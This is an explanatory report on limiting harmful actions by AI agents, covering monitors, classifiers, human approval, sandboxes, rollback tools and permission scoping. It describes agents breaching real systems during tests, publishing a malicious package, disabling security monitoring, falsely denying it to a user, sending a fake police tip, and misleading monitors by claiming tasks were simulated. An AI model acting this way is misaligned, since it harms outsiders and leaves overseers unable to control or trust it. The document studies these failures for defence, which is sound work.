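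A language model assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of text, and these are more spread out when the prediction is less certain. The researchers measured this spread at the points where an agent named a suspect. They trained a simple program on earlier games to estimate the group's chance of success from the spread and the number of turns played. If the estimate fell too low, the game restarted, at most once or twice.

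This raised the success rate by 6 to 11 percentage points in the first version, depending on the model, and by 4 to 7 in the second. It also made games 1.4 to 1.9 times as long. With one model, restarting only the agent that had triggered the alarm did not help, probably because the misleading messages were still in the shared conversation. When the researchers read 50 alarms, they found a recognisable problem in 76%, most often false information that an agent had shared.

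They also tested groups that fish from a shared stock, which doubles each round up to its original size. Caught fish can't go back, so the monitor could only restart the latest discussion. Groups using the model Qwen-1.5-110B kept the stock alive in 55% of games with the monitor and 35% without. Each condition had only 20 games and the margin of error was about 20 points either way, so some or all of that gain may be luck. Groups using GPT-4o never ran out of fish in either condition, but they used 76% of the sustainable catch with the monitor and 69% without.

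The method doesn't require knowing why an agent misbehaves, but it works by detecting uncertainty, so it is best suited to mistakes. An agent that believes a planted instruction is genuine, or that has decided to break a rule, may not be uncertain at all. The models also date from 2024, and the researchers needed finished games to train the monitor. A company may not have comparable examples of a rare and expensive kind of failure.

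### Anthropic's two explanations

Anthropic's reports on its own security tests show how hard it is to establish what an agent intended. After OpenAI disclosed the intrusion at Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its records of 141,006 test runs for anything similar. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes the three incidents Anthropic found. In each, an agent had to retrieve a hidden string from a fictional company's computers. Its instructions stated that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that supplied the tests, had left the connection open.

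- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public store from which people install most Python software. Fifteen real systems ran it before PyPI removed it within the hour. One of them leaked a credential, which the agent used to enter a security company's live database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one. It downloaded users' records and, in the most aggressive of four runs, apparently deleted a user's account.
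- An internal research model broke into an unrelated organisation's system after its assigned target had shut down. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.

Anyone who registers can publish on PyPI, so the open connection amounted to write access to a store that strangers rely on.

Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment (a harness is the software around the model). Its models had treated everything they could reach as part of the exercise, arguably with good reason. Only the newest of the three models had stopped. Anthropic saw this as consistent with better behaviour in more advanced models, but cautioned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison. Axios similarly concluded in *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* that the models had stayed focused on their assigned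 tasks.

A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) added two alignment failures to the operational one but left open how much the models had known. On 9 September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) revised the original explanation. It attributed the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, in which a model keeps pursuing its task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic admitted that in July it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed.

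The case against Mythos 5 is the strongest. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run separately, and the copies judged that 79% of it probably came from real systems. During the run, the agent had clearly identified such evidence as real in only about 1% of its steps. The researchers then replayed the run from the point where the agent was about to commit to publishing the package. When they added clearer signs that the internet was real, the agent mentioned this possibility in 88% of replays, up from about 11%. The share of replays in which it kept acting outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%.

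An agent that was honestly mistaken should change what it does when it gets better evidence. Mythos 5 mostly changed what it wrote rather than what it did. It reliably abandoned its original route only when a message stated outright that the computer it was contacting was live on the public internet, and in 22% of those replays it still looked for a simulated way to publish the package.

Opus 4.7 comes closer to an honest mistake. Its working text described the company as real, but it assumed that the organisers had made the company part of the exercise. Proof that the business had existed for years made no difference. A notice that access was forbidden cut the share of replays in which the agent touched the company's system from about 69% to 23%, and in nearly all of those remaining it only read from the system. A more forceful notice cut the share to zero. Its false belief was about permission,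 and correcting that belief changed its behaviour. It was still reckless, because it almost never checked whether it had permission before it attacked.

When the researchers replayed the research model's run from the moment it had stopped, it backed off within ten steps in only 5.5% of replays, so the most encouraging evidence in the July report probably depended heavily on luck. But when they gave it a way to end a broken task without penalty, it gave up every time within four steps of losing its target. In a fourth incident, which Anthropic found later, an early version of Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon its task, but the command for doing so did not work.

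Anthropic also ran eight models through simulations of these situations. In the first column below, a severely harmful action means faking an identity, planting something malicious, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. The second column covers non-security coding tasks that an agent could finish only by probing or crossing the boundary of its sandbox.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
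|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The program running the simulation was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and in every harmful run of the hacking exercise the model had correctly concluded that at least part of the scene was fake. These figures therefore don't estimate how often the models would do harm in ordinary use. The differences between models are more informative. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 decided they were in a simulation less often than Mythos 5 did, and they were also less likely to do severe harm when they did. Mythos 5's belief that it was in a simulation therefore explains only part of its harmful behaviour.

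Some of the rest may stem from a choice Anthropic made in training. It trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting failure when something legitimately blocked a task. It released the version trained without those exercises, partly because employees found it much more usable, and now considers that choice a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour. Avizienis and colleagues would class the choice as a deliberate, non-malicious development fault, a kind they trace mainly to trade-offs such as making a system easier to use.

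### What a confession is worth

The agent that deleted PocketOS's database wrote a confession, which Crane mentioned in the title of his post. A model generates a confession as it does any other text, by producing a plausible reply to the question and the record of events it receives. The reply may draw only on what an outsider could find in the same record, though readers naturally take it as an admission by someone who remembers what they did and why.

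In interviews, Anthropic's models gave different answers depending on how researchers questioned them. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary question, and in 27% when the researchers presented the question as a private note that operators would not read. Opus 4.7 said in 75% of its answers that it was authorised to attack the company. When the researchers then asked exactly who had authorised the attack, the model conceded every time that it had no authorisation.

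Models will also confess to things they have not done. The researchers presented the records of the three incidents to Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 as the models' own earlier work and asked whether the reasoning was biased. Both admitted that it was in all or nearly all of their answers, although other models had done the reasoning. These admissions cannot be memories of having acted in bad faith, though they may be a welcome sign of candour.

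An explanation written during the event can also mislead. One of Anthropic's automated monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when given the agent's working text, and about 50% when the researchers removed that text. The monitor had treated the activity as allowed because the agent repeatedly stated that everything was simulated.

A confession can still help investigators when it describes an action, because they can verify that, unlike a statement about motive. Under questioning, Opus 4.7 mentioned a request that had probably deleted a real user's account, and the company's logs could confirm whether it had.

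Replaying a run with one detail changed gives better evidence of intent than asking the agent. If an agent deletes a live table but leaves it alone in replays where the table has a clearer label, the operator has good reason to call the deletion a mistake and fix the label. If the agent still deletes the table, better labels won't help. Anthropic acknowledges that replays can mislead, since a model may misbehave in one partly because the earlier steps it sees already contain misbehaviour.

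Replays also require a full record of the run. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that incident reports rely largely on public data, which leave out sensitive material such as an agent's working text and browsing history. According to The Decoder, the outside investigator METR thinks an investigation should establish which models were involved, under what conditions and with which safeguards active. In May 2026 METR used extensive non-public information from four AI companies to document 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

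Few businesses could carry out an inquiry like Anthropic's. Anthropic had full access to its own models, but it still took about six weeks to get from the first report to the revised explanation, and its researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant. A firm with a missing database can't wait that long to decide what its agents may change. Anthropic also replayed parts of the first three incidents with a program that blocks dangerous actions. Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company once the program blocked it. The research model rarely continued its attack after a block, though the program would have blocked only 7% of its actions. Mythos 5 often tried a slightly different way of doing the same thing. An operator who can't tell which kind of agent caused the damage needs limits that would hold against one that keeps trying.

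## Instructions, human approval or enforced limits

The shop's owner could prevent large refunds by telling the billing agent never to pay more than $200, having staff approve every refund, or setting the payment system to reject refunds over $200. An instruction works only if the agent follows it, and approval works only if the person reads the request before agreeing to it. A limit in the payment system depends on neither, but someone has to set it up correctly.

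### Instructions with gaps

The code freeze at Replit and the project rules at PocketOS were both instructions, and neither protected the data. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) gives a longer list of cases, in which models ran commands on an outside server, submitted sensitive forms, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits in their own web tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

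Anthropic regards most of these cases as persistence. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that Claude, when it meets an obstacle, "works around a restriction instead of stopping". In one case, Mythos 5 queried a state agency's database without paying the fee while helping an Anthropic researcher with a statistics project.

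Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes the case that drew the most attention. Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia that had a form for sending tips to the police. The agent wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, although the page contained no description, and submitted the form. The tip was marked as spam and never reached an investigator.

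Anthropic had told the agent never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it had not ruled out submitting forms. Anthropic thinks the agent was only producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone, so the fake murder tip it sent to police looks more like a mistake than a workaround. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*, reports that agents also filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a State Department form and that the department processed none of them.

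A list of forbidden actions protects only against the actions its author thought of. Software that let the agent read pages but not send anything would have stopped the tip and the visa applications, even if nobody had thought about police websites.

When an instruction fails, nobody may notice for weeks. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, ten weeks after the agent sent it, and the police called the delay "unacceptable". If software had refused the submission, it could have logged the refusal that night. Anthropic has now turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It has also built tools that blocked every case in the report in tests, though new cases will be harder to block.

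### Routine instructions read as permission

An instruction can even contribute to the harm. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes an OpenAI agent that was carrying out a repair on 3 October. During an earlier search of old messages on the workplace chat service Slack, the agent had been instructed not to send any messages. It treated this as a reason to turn off automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team.

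OpenAI discovered the other case on 6 October. An agent was moving a program to a new system and had an existing version to copy. It removed the program's connection to the monitoring system to match that version, then falsely told the user that it had not removed the connection.

Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards, so neither had overlooked them. OpenAI thinks the behaviour may be "benign" over-persistence but says it has no "satisfying explanation" yet. The false denial is the hardest part to attribute to an overly literal reading of instructions.

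OpenAI's systems did not stop either run automatically, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revises Agent Review as Researcher Flags Oversight Risk* (2026). OpenAI has since revised a review check for its coding agents. In the same article, a cybersecurity researcher warned that monitoring is unreliable when the monitored agent can disable it. OpenAI could instruct the agent never to change the monitoring, but the agent would have to interpret that instruction too. Removing the agent's permission to change the monitoring would avoid this problem.

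### Newer models break fewer limits

Models have become better at respecting limits, in some tests by a wide margin. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports on tests in which Anthropic weakened a sandbox. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2.

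Earlier models show a similar trend. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on an Anthropic safety document, describes coding tests in which researchers had written the start of the model's output. Opus 4.6 behaved destructively in 40% to 48% of cases and Mythos Preview in 18% to 25%.

The drop from 39% to 3.1% is large, but an agent that came across 22 such openings would still have about an even chance of using at least one, if each choice were independent. The rate in ordinary work could be lower, because most sandboxes have fewer openings than a deliberately weakened one. It could also be higher, because Mythos 5.2 was more likely than other recent Claude models to say it suspected a test, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

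Progress has also been uneven. In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise, Mythos 5 caused severe harm far more often than the older models. A company that relies on its agent's good behaviour therefore has to recheck that behaviour each time it changes the model, whereas a database permission stays the same.

Most of these figures come from the developers themselves. Bot Mutiny quotes Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, who welcomed Anthropic's October disclosure but said it underscored the need for "independent, credible, third-party verification".

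### People approve almost everything

Human approval is meant to catch an agent's poor judgement, but users may accept nearly every request. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and the company's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%.

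A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless, because if 97% of commands are safe, someone who reads every one will approve 97%. To find out whether people were reading, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

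Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more approval requests. Engineers call this decline approval fatigue.

Anthropic gave the same commands to a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow each action. The published totals give these results for the 1,053 commands:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
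| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The classifier alone stopped 89.0% of the commands. Requiring the tester's approval as well would have raised this to only 89.6%, so a tired reviewer adds very little to a reasonably good automatic check.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so an engineer with a live database at stake might read requests more carefully. Anthropic also sells Claude Code and published the study to explain why it was replacing manual approval with the classifier. Even so, a refusal rate of 17% among people who had seen few requests is low enough that the main finding probably holds outside the study.

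Asking for approval too often can also leave a company with less protection than asking rarely, because users turn the checks off. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either used a mode that skips permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, which are typed commands that can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Gusto, one of Anthropic's customers, adopted the classifier because permission fatigue was leading its engineers to bypass the checks entirely.

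People do pay attention to some requests. When Claude Code presented a plan for a whole piece of work, users rejected 39% of the plans. Some of those rejections were presumably about quality rather than safety, but they show that people were reading. A plan is easier to judge than a single command, and it comes when the user expects to make a decision. The shop's owner would probably benefit more from staff who review five unusual refunds a day than from staff who click through every refund.

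### A classifier in place of the person

Anthropic made the classifier the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026. It had designed the classifier around four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous:

- Overeager behaviour: the agent understands the user's goal but goes further than the user would approve, for example by using a credential it happened to find.
- Honest mistakes: the agent thinks a shared resource exists only for testing, or that somebody else's branch is its own.
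- Prompt injection: planted text redirects the agent.
- A misaligned model: the agent pursues a goal of its own, which Anthropic says it does not currently see in practice.

Anthropic uses "misaligned" narrowly here, so an agent that knowingly breaks a limit to finish its task would count as overeager. The list has no entry for clashes between agents, although the behavior in one of Anthropic's examples could easily cause one. When a user wrote "cancel my job", the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which might have belonged to somebody else.

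The classifier sees the user's messages and the actions the agent proposes. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, so that they cannot lead the classifier to a bad decision, and the material the agent has read, which may contain planted instructions. A quick check errs towards blocking, and a slower one then reconsiders whatever the first flagged.

| Test | Error rate of the quick check | Error rate of both checks together |
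|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by agents at Anthropic | 8.5% blocked wrongly | 0.4% blocked wrongly |
| 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% missed | 17% missed |
| 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed |

The slower check removes most needless interruptions but lets more dangerous actions through. The sample included only 52 overeager actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

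A 17% miss rate matters more if an agent keeps trying. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If an agent tried a forbidden action in three different ways, each with an independent 17% chance of passing, at least one would pass 43% of the time. Anthropic says Claude usually finds a safer route after a block or asks the user, so the 43% figure is pessimistic.

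Groups of agents need additional checks. When an orchestrator gives a subagent a task, a classifier that monitors only the subagent would treat the instruction as a user's request, so a task that no person wanted would appear authorised. Anthropic therefore runs the classifier when one agent delegates to another, and the classifier can block the hand-off. It runs again when the subagent finishes, in case planted text has hijacked the subagent, but then it only adds a warning to the results.

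Anthropic examined sessions from real use that its safety systems had flagged, looking for serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database. It found such harm in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

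### Limits that the system enforces

Instructions, human approval and classifiers all make harmful writes less frequent. An enforced limit reduces the damage an agent can do when those methods fail. A payment system that rejects refunds above $200 only compares the amount with the limit, so the agent's judgement and motives don't affect the result.

An agent's write has to be checked before it happens. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a service that watches customers' agents and can stop a conversation. The service does not hold each action for review, so a harmful action may be complete before the service identifies it, and stopping the agent does not undo it. For some kinds of request the service only sends an alert, and it does not cover others. OpenAI advises customers to keep other safeguards, including human approval for consequential actions. By contrast, Anthropic now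 has a classifier for its own tests that blocks an escape attempt before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

An enforced limit also has to exist in practice. In the hacking tests where Claude reached real companies, the barrier between the agents and the internet existed only in their instructions. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the same outside partner had built all four of the evaluations involved, so the missing barrier affected a whole family of tests. When Anthropic searched recent tests that ran inside its own sandbox software, it found no model that had broken through the boundary to reach unauthorized outside resources. Models had used various configuration errors, so the sandbox's setup was a bigger weakness in those tests than the software itself, but none of the errors led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

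Agents increasingly configure some of these permissions themselves, so enforced limits again depend partly on their judgement. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data. Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account, and a classifier blocked the change. If it had gone through, the cloud provider would have enforced a permission that was far too broad.

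An agent that finds a spare credential can get around even a well-configured limit, as one did at PocketOS. Anthropic's internal log describes another agent that failed to log in and began searching the computer for other tokens. An operator has to search the same places to find out what an agent can actually change, then remove any credentials found there or reduce their permissions.

Capable agents have also got past technical limits that their developers had put in place.

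### The case for better-trained models

Some people conclude from failures like these that tighter permissions don't fix the cause. thezvi thinks outside controls are a useful extra layer, and that OpenAI was right to build some, but that the underlying fault is in the models. When a model circumvents its restrictions to complete a task, even though the user obviously doesn't want that, thezvi calls it the most classic alignment failure of all.

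There are good practical reasons to put training first. Permissions cover only the cases that somebody foresaw, while good judgement also helps in the others. A sensible model would not have sent the murder tip, whatever its instructions left out. When a developer improves a model, every customer benefits at once, whereas permissions depend on thousands of companies configuring their own systems, which many do badly. More capable models are also better at finding gaps in any fixed set of limits, so a limit that is strong enough this year may not be next year.

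The best evidence for this position comes from a test of prompt injection that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times for each model. With no extra safeguards, an average of 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, compared with 19.03% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Adding OpenAI's automatic reviewer reduced that rate to 5.83%, so the choice of model made a larger difference than the reviewer. Anthropic paid for the test, and OpenAI updated its reviewer soon afterwards. But the attackers had developed their attacks against an older Claude model, which doesn't suggest that they favored Claude.

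Training also seems to affect how agents react when they get stuck, as Anthropic concluded about the exercises it had left out of Mythos 5's training. Its September assessment found that the models in its security incidents never tried to hide evidence or strayed from their assigned exercises. Excessive persistence may be easier to train away than a model's own hidden goal.

However, success on one test may not carry over to another. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog reports substantial progress on earlier tests in which models resorted to blackmail, but describes four new kinds of failure, with examples such as altering records and hiding a code change. Anthropic acknowledged in October that alignment training alone is not sufficient, at least in the short term.

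The disagreement is mostly about whether anyone can verify that a model is reliable enough to keep a dangerous permission. The shop's owner cannot confirm that the deployment agent will almost never delete live data, but can immediately revoke its permission to do so. The agent can still release software without that permission. OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face intrusion with stricter alignment requirements and more isolated sandboxes. Training matters most for writes the agent needs to do its job, because revoking permission for those writes would stop the work.

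## Undoing bad writes, and what restrictions cost

The shop's billing agent has to issue refunds and its deployment agent has to release software, so the owner cannot take those permissions away. But the owner can have the agents write in a way that leaves time to check the result or restore the old version. This can greatly reduce the damage from each harmful write, though it does not make such writes rarer.

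Researchers have only recently built tools for undoing agents' bad writes. Ding and colleagues call rollback the rarest capability in the research they surveyed, which deals more with storing and finding information than with repairing it.

### Snapshots and branches

A snapshot is a saved copy of a system at one moment. If an agent corrupts the shop's price list at 12:10, staff can restore the snapshot from noon, but they will lose any correct price changes colleagues made after it was taken.

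Newer tools can take snapshots quickly because they copy only what has changed. In preliminary tests, Ang, Huang and colleagues (*Agentic Data Environments*, 2026) saved the state of a file system in 66 milliseconds, whatever its size, while ordinary container software took 11.21 seconds to save 2 GB.

A snapshot of the agent's own machine leaves out everything the agent changed elsewhere. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that corrects records in a remote database and writes a local report of its corrections. Restoring the local machine removes the report but leaves the corrections in place. The paper's system therefore also records the old values before each database change so that it can restore them. Engineers call a step that offsets an earlier one a compensating action.

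In tests on system and database administration, Planarian increased task time by 1% to 3%. After a rollback, the agent keeps a record of what it tried, which should make it less likely to repeat the mistake. Planarian also rejects any remote request that it cannot compensate for, so it restricts writes as well as undoing them.

A branch of a database, like a branch of a code repository, is a separate version that an agent can change without affecting the original. *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that is adding loyalty tiers to a company's customer records. The agent creates a branch and adds an empty column for the tier. It then creates a second branch from the first and fills in the column from payment histories, but tests show that this puts almost every customer in the lowest tier. The agent creates a third branch from the first, using different thresholds,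 and this one passes the tests. It merges the third branch into the main database, which never contained the bad tiers, and deletes the other branches.

Agents on the database service Neon created 20 times as many branches as people and performed 50 times as many rollbacks, according to *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025). Current databases handle this workload poorly. *BranchBench* found that Neon was 25 times slower than its competitor Dolt at creating a branch and 1,500 times slower at switching between branches, while Dolt's reads became 5 to 4,000 times slower as branches and changes accumulated. *Agentic Data Environments* reports that in a search that needed 1,000 steps, Neon completed 3% before reaching its branch limit, and a version of Dolt completed 17% in two hours.

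These limits probably matter little for the loyalty tiers, which needed three branches. A bigger gap is that *BranchBench* tested one task at a time, with nobody else using the database. In a multi-agent system, other agents may change the main database before an agent merges its branch.

### Staged changes and transactions

Software holds a staged change until the change passes a check, as in GitHub's separate write step. For example, an agent's email might wait in an outbox until a person or program releases it. A transaction groups several writes so that either all of them take effect or none do.

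*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) combines undoing some actions with delaying others. In its example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a rental car, then sends a confirmation email. The software makes the bookings immediately but holds the email. If the flight booking fails, it cancels the hotel and the car, perhaps for a fee, and discards the email so that the customer doesn't receive a false confirmation.

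The researchers tested this with 500 emails that should never have gone out, because the work behind them had failed or become outdated.

| Method | Invalid emails that escaped, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Hold each email until the whole transaction succeeds | 0 |
| Send at once and compensate afterwards | 400 |
| Return to an earlier checkpoint and try again | 200 |
| Hold irreversible actions, but with email wrongly classified | 300 |

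Every method delivered all 500 valid emails, so holding the invalid ones did not block legitimate work. The last row shows that the protection depends on someone classifying each tool correctly.

Some undo steps also need preparation. A deleted database can't be reconstructed from the command that deleted it, so *CoAgent* (2026) requires each tool to save whatever its undo will need before it acts. A tool that deletes a database, for example, first makes a full copy. Tools that send external email or make payments have no undo, so the software holds their requests until agents with earlier claims have finished.

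Staging can also reveal harm that no single step would show. In *Cordon*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that reads logs containing a secret key, summarises them and prepares a message to the on-call team. Each step is reasonable, but together they may put the key in a chat channel. Cordon keeps the agent's file changes in a separate copy and its messages in an outbox, then checks the whole task before releasing anything. It stopped all 45 risky tasks in a test, though the researchers had designed those tasks around the kinds of risk Cordon looks for.

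Its recovery results are more informative. Cordon undid a failed step in a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and the agent could continue properly in all 15 trials. The standard restore command in Git, the most common version-control software, left a median of 73 differences in the files, and the agent could not continue in any of 15 trials. One reason is that the command restores only files Git tracks, and an agent may have created others.

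### Reversible and irreversible writes

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring things exactly. There must be a complete record of the earlier state. Whoever is undoing the change must be able to write that state back without anyone else's help. And nobody outside may have seen the change or acted on it. Applied to some common writes, the conditions give roughly these results:

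| Write | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|
| Changing a row in a table that keeps old versions | Yes, if nobody has relied on the new value |
| Deleting a database | Yes, if a complete copy survives somewhere the agent could not delete it |
| Booking a hotel room | Partly, by cancelling and perhaps paying a fee |
| Making a payment | Not reliably, since getting the money back may depend on the recipient |
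| Sending an email | No, because the recipient may already have read it |
| Leaking a password | No; staff can change the password but cannot recover what someone has already copied |
| Saving a note that other agents act on | The note, yes; their actions, only if each is reversible |

Irreversible tools are common. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that agents can use, judged that 203 of them change something, and labelled 115 of those (57%) as irreversible. These labels are drafts. When Sufi reviewed a sample with help from an AI, 75 of 148 ratings matched the original labels and 67 classed the tool's changes as harder to undo.

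A tool's name may not be enough to tell whether its action can be undone. In tests, reopening a closed browser tab recovered unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. None of the three recovered it from a more elaborate editor. An agent that closes a tab may therefore destroy a colleague's draft or do no harm, depending on the browser and the website.

Bad writes are hardest to undo when several agents or people write to the same place. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent and then a second writer edit the same file. Restoring the whole file to its original state erased the second writer's work in every test. Merging the versions removed only the agent's edit when the two had changed different paragraphs. When they had changed the same line, the software left the file unchanged for someone to resolve. In another test, a command meant to undo the agent's latest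 change to a code repository removed a colleague's later change from the current version and left the agent's in place.

*EvoUndo* (2026) found the same problem in the software around agents. In 300 tests, the task was to undo one change while preserving a later, valid one. Restoring a full snapshot failed every time, while restoring only the parts the first change had touched succeeded in 159 cases, or 53%. Planarian avoids the problem by assuming that nobody else changes the part of the remote service the agent is using, but operators of multi-agent systems often cannot assume this.

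An undo button can give false confidence. *Task-State Governance* (2026) recommends that the rollback screen mark every effect that the software cannot reverse, to prevent a "dangerous illusion of complete reversibility".

### What narrower permissions cost

Restrictions have a cost too. The best recent measurements suggest that removing unneeded permissions costs little, while removing needed ones costs a lot.

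*PRISM* (2026) tests a method that tries to leave agents only the tools their tasks require. Agents with full access carried out at least one high-risk action in 58.2% of cases, compared with 6.1% after the method trimmed their permissions. They completed slightly fewer tasks, but the drop was small enough that it could be due to chance. The remaining failures were concentrated in tasks that required write access, where trimming permissions helps least.

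*SkillScope* (2026) compared two ways to restrict skills, which are add-on packages of instructions and tools for agents. Deleting excessive privileges substantially harmed legitimate work. When those privileges were available only if the current task required them, agents still completed all 249 tasks tested, and the number of task sequences with excessive privileges fell from 249 to 27.

Companies usually assign employees' permissions by job because adjusting them for every task would be impractical. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents' permissions can be set for each task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out the permissions when it assigns the task. If the software misreads the task, it will block useful work or allow too much.

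There may also be no single right set of permissions for a task. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permissions that Microsoft and Google publish for their services. It found more than one smallest set for 30% to 33% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to Microsoft's business services, and the alternatives allowed different operations. For Google the figure was 3.2%. An administrator choosing between such sets needs to know which extra operations would do more damage. Microsoft's own scale for rating permissions is little help, since it gives the same level to one that covers 355 operations and another that covers 11.

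Asking for approval has a more visible drawback, which is delay. When Cordon's testers approved every request, the average task took 31.35 seconds instead of 25.55, an increase of 22.7%. Cordon did not noticeably reduce success on ordinary tasks. Agents completed 90.0% of one set with it and 87.5% without it, and all of another set either way.

Waghmare and Sufi found that sorting actions by reversibility barely reduced the number of approval requests. They applied their rules to recordings of an older Claude model. Of 770 ordinary tasks that the agent had completed, only 119 would have run without a request. A cruder rule that mainly separated reading from writing would have left 118 uninterrupted. Because people quickly tire of approving requests, a company would do better to make more of its writes reversible than to classify them in more detail.

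### The security tax

Some defences try to make an agent more suspicious without changing its permissions. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, measured how this affects cooperation. They simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents and sent one of them a malicious message intended to make the group wreck the laboratory. The message could spread as agents passed on versions of it.

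The researchers tried two kinds of defence. One added a safety instruction, and the other gave each agent a "vaccine", a false memory of having handled a malicious message safely. Both defences had a passive version, in which the agent only refuses, and an active version, in which it also tries to stop the message from spreading. In a separate test, they measured cooperation by making odd but harmless requests.

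| Defence | Runs in which the laboratory survived | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instruction | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instruction | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The instructions, not the vaccines, therefore made the models less willing to accept harmless requests. The drop was largest for one version of GPT-4o, whose acceptance rate fell from 91.7% to 26.1% with the passive instruction and 16.7% with the active one, although the laboratory survived every run with either instruction. The vaccines were not reliable for every model. GPT-4o mini wrecked the laboratory in half its runs with or without the passive vaccine.

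These figures are averages across five OpenAI models from 2024, with 36 runs for each model and defence. Accepting odd requests is also only a rough measure of cooperation, because a group that refuses some of them might still do its ordinary work well.

None of these defences limited what the agents could do, so safety depended on the agent that ran the laboratory's robot, or an earlier agent, becoming suspicious. If the robot's software had rejected dangerous mixtures, the agents could have kept trusting one another without wrecking anything. The study is therefore better evidence against relying on the agents' suspicion than against limiting writes.

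Later work supports this distinction but does not repeat the experiment. Wu and colleagues, who found that agents often continue harmful work they inherit, also tested whether supposedly separate coding agents could communicate. With one popular tool's default settings, a program in one agent's container could read data from another's over a shared network. Turning off the receiving container's network blocked the transfer, and local commands still worked. That restriction would not hinder an agent that only edits local files, but an agent that has to download packages would need a narrower one.

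### What a shared forum is worth

The strongest objection to isolating agents is that they may do better work when they share what they learn. Anthropic tested this by having agents search 15 open-source projects for security flaws. It gave 45 agents their own virtual machines and a shared forum where they could coordinate and review one another's findings. Another agent judged which findings were new and valid. For comparison, Anthropic ran independent agents that each searched an assigned part of the code.

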